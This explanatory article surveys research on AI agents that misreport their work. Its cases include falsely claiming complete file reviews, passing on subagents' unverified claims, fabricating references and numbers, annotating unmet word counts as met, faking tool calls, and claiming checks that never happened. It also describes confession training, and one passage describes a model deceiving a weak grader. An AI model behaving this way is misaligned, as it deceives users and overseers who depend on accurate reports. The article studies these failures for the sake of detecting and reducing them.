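| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58 | 8 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 2 | 75 |
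| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10 | 66 | 76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74 | 9 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64 | 19 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 63 | 22 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34 | 56 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58 | 37 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56 | 40 | 96 |

Which model looks most honest depends on whether omissions count against it. Claude Opus 5 misled least often overall, but when it did, it always made an explicit false claim. Grok-4.6 rarely made explicit false claims and usually just didn't mention the files it hadn't read. An omission isn't strictly an overclaim, because it doesn't report any work, but the prompt had asked the agents how they scoped their reviews, so an agent that didn't mention the unread files left out part of the answer.

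Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the false claims weren't mostly slips by agents that had overlooked a file or two.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they made demanding partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Developers have since released newer models than those in the table.

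Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, since a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether a claimed review took place. They didn't test this explanation. OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their incomplete runs were still misleading.

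### The defects they missed

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success when it has failed. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that didn't disclose the gap in their review missed 42.0%.

The agents that admitted their reviews were partial missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were hard to find. Ranking the reports by defects found would therefore put the most candid ones last, although only readers of those reports knew that the remaining files still needed checking.

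Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. They therefore missed many defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, and their false claims to have checked hid this from the user.

### Handing the work to other agents

Many agents can pass parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models to measure the effect of using subagents. They required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

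Delegation made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched by the main agent or its subagents rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, calculated from the paper's figures, because many more reviews were complete. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports was higher with subagents. This doesn't necessarily mean that delegating makes an agent less candid, because those reviews may have differed from the ones that delegation completed.

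Delegation also makes it harder to tell who misled the user. The main agent may see only its subagents' summaries and repeat in good faith that they read everything, like the company spokesperson Evans and colleagues describe. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. So when a product promises that many agents will verify one another's work, a user needs the subagents' logs as well as the main agent's.

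### A receipt for each statement

A list of opened files can disprove "I read everything", but it doesn't show where a particular fact came from. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that each statement needs a receipt, a pointer to specific evidence that someone else can check in a preserved file. A citation is only the model's claim that such evidence exists, and a receipt is useless to a reader who can't open the file.

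Sánchez gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Mixing the relevant documents with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Sánchez also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With the documents mixed, 72% of the wrong answers that included a rating were rated 80 or more. A provisional regrading, which accepted more answers as correct, reduced this to about half. These figures are a good reason not to accept a model's confidence in place of evidence, but they don't measure how well receipts work.

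Sánchez also describes an exchange with Claude Fable 5, which was helping him write the paper. The model gave him accurate tables of results along with three false claims about the study, including a wrong description of what one of the study's programs did. It stated the true and false claims in the same tone. After he checked the documents and challenged it, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." A receipt for the tables wouldn't have covered the claims about the study, so Sánchez wants one for every statement.

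References are easier to check this way. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents involving AI systems their group built for Earth science research. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs (the permanent identifiers of published papers) appeared in none of the search results the agent saw. Some had formatting errors that suggested the model had produced them from memory. The group's software now compares every DOI with the sources the agent retrieved.

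If a reference is missing from a session's search results, the agent didn't find it in those searches, so presenting it as a finding of the review would be false. The paper may still exist, since a model may remember a real DOI from training. The incidents don't show how often such false reports occur, because the group recorded notable failures rather than a representative sample.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

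Some AI agents now run experiments and write papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which a language-model judge passed 21 of 135 on research integrity. Some of the failed papers overstated how much work the agent had done. One reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. However, the pass rate depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a second model passed 12, while the original judge passed 6.

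Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 211 reported numbers in 18 papers by hand and found 53 that the agent's files didn't support. Six of these were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of the second kind. In one paper, the only match in the files for a figure on the extra operations in a quantum circuit was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

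A simple search therefore gives little protection. Checking whether each number appeared anywhere in the files would have accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results. To find out whether a number came from the right place, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper (*C*) with the words attached to each matching entry in the files (*E*), such as a column heading. The score is

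|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

which is the number of shared words divided by the square roots of two other counts, all the different words in both texts and the words in the paper's text. Suppose the paper's sentence has nine relevant words, the entry has four, and they share three. There are ten different words in total, so the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32. An entry with 40 words that shared the same three would score only 0.15, because a long entry is likely to share a few words with almost any sentence.

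The program repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten alternatives. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those came from the right source. But 80 of the 126 uncertified results also came from the right source, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence against a number. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised far more of the correctly sourced numbers when it judged the same evidence, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

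Rerunning the code can leave a false account undetected. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experiment can reproduce the reported number while using a different method from the one the paper describes. An auditor therefore has to compare the code with the described method, as well as the output with the reported result. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of 188 AI-generated projects from their audit, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable.

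### Training a model to confess

When no one can inspect the log, the model might still report what it failed to do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

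In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning trace, the model writes that exact counting is hard and that it should approximate. It then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the confession, it admits that it didn't meet the requirement and that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a model might learn to admit that it reported a check it never made, even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that cheating has a 50% chance of reward and an honest attempt only 10%. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead show how it cheated, which the grader can easily verify. If that earns the reward more than half the time, an honest confession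 has a better chance of reward than a denial. In an experiment with a weak grader, the model learned to deceive the grader in its answers, but when it had broken the rules, its rate of confessing approached 100%.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model obeyed. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, the model usually failed to confess because it was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake.

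Confessions should be fairly good at exposing overclaims, because an agent that skipped 40 files usually has a record in its context of the files it opened. They would work less well for an agent that trusted a subagent's false summary, because nothing in its context would show that the summary was false. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions its developers thought to ask. In tests of whether something such as a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning trace. A confession may therefore be better evidence of whether a check took place than of whether it affected the answer.

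### What a log leaves out

A log can show that a reported check never happened only if the check would have left an entry. If a model's output reports a search of a register, the log should contain that search. But rechecking a date from memory uses no tool, so an empty log doesn't show that the recheck never happened.

Logs can also be wrong. In one system that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe, a software change broke the literature search, and the system recorded each crash as a search that had found nothing. It then reported that there were no relevant documents. That statement matched the log but was false. The group discovered the problem only when someone reviewed the records and found 28 identical errors. Agents have also faked tool calls in their transcripts, so developers need to keep logs where the agent can't alter them.

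Even a complete and accurate log shows only that the check ran and what text it returned. The model may not have used that text. In another incident, an agent averaging ocean data found the file of grid cell areas it needed to weight the average correctly, but then used a rough formula based on latitude instead. The log would support a claim that the agent had found the right file, although the file had no effect on the result.

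Smyth and colleagues describe a similar problem with proofs. They gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to approve or reject the proof. In some runs the model approved it and restated the flawed step in its correct form, without mentioning the change. In its reports on these runs, the model also claimed that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking what was on the page. The log would show that the model had received every line of the file, but not whether its check affected the decision.
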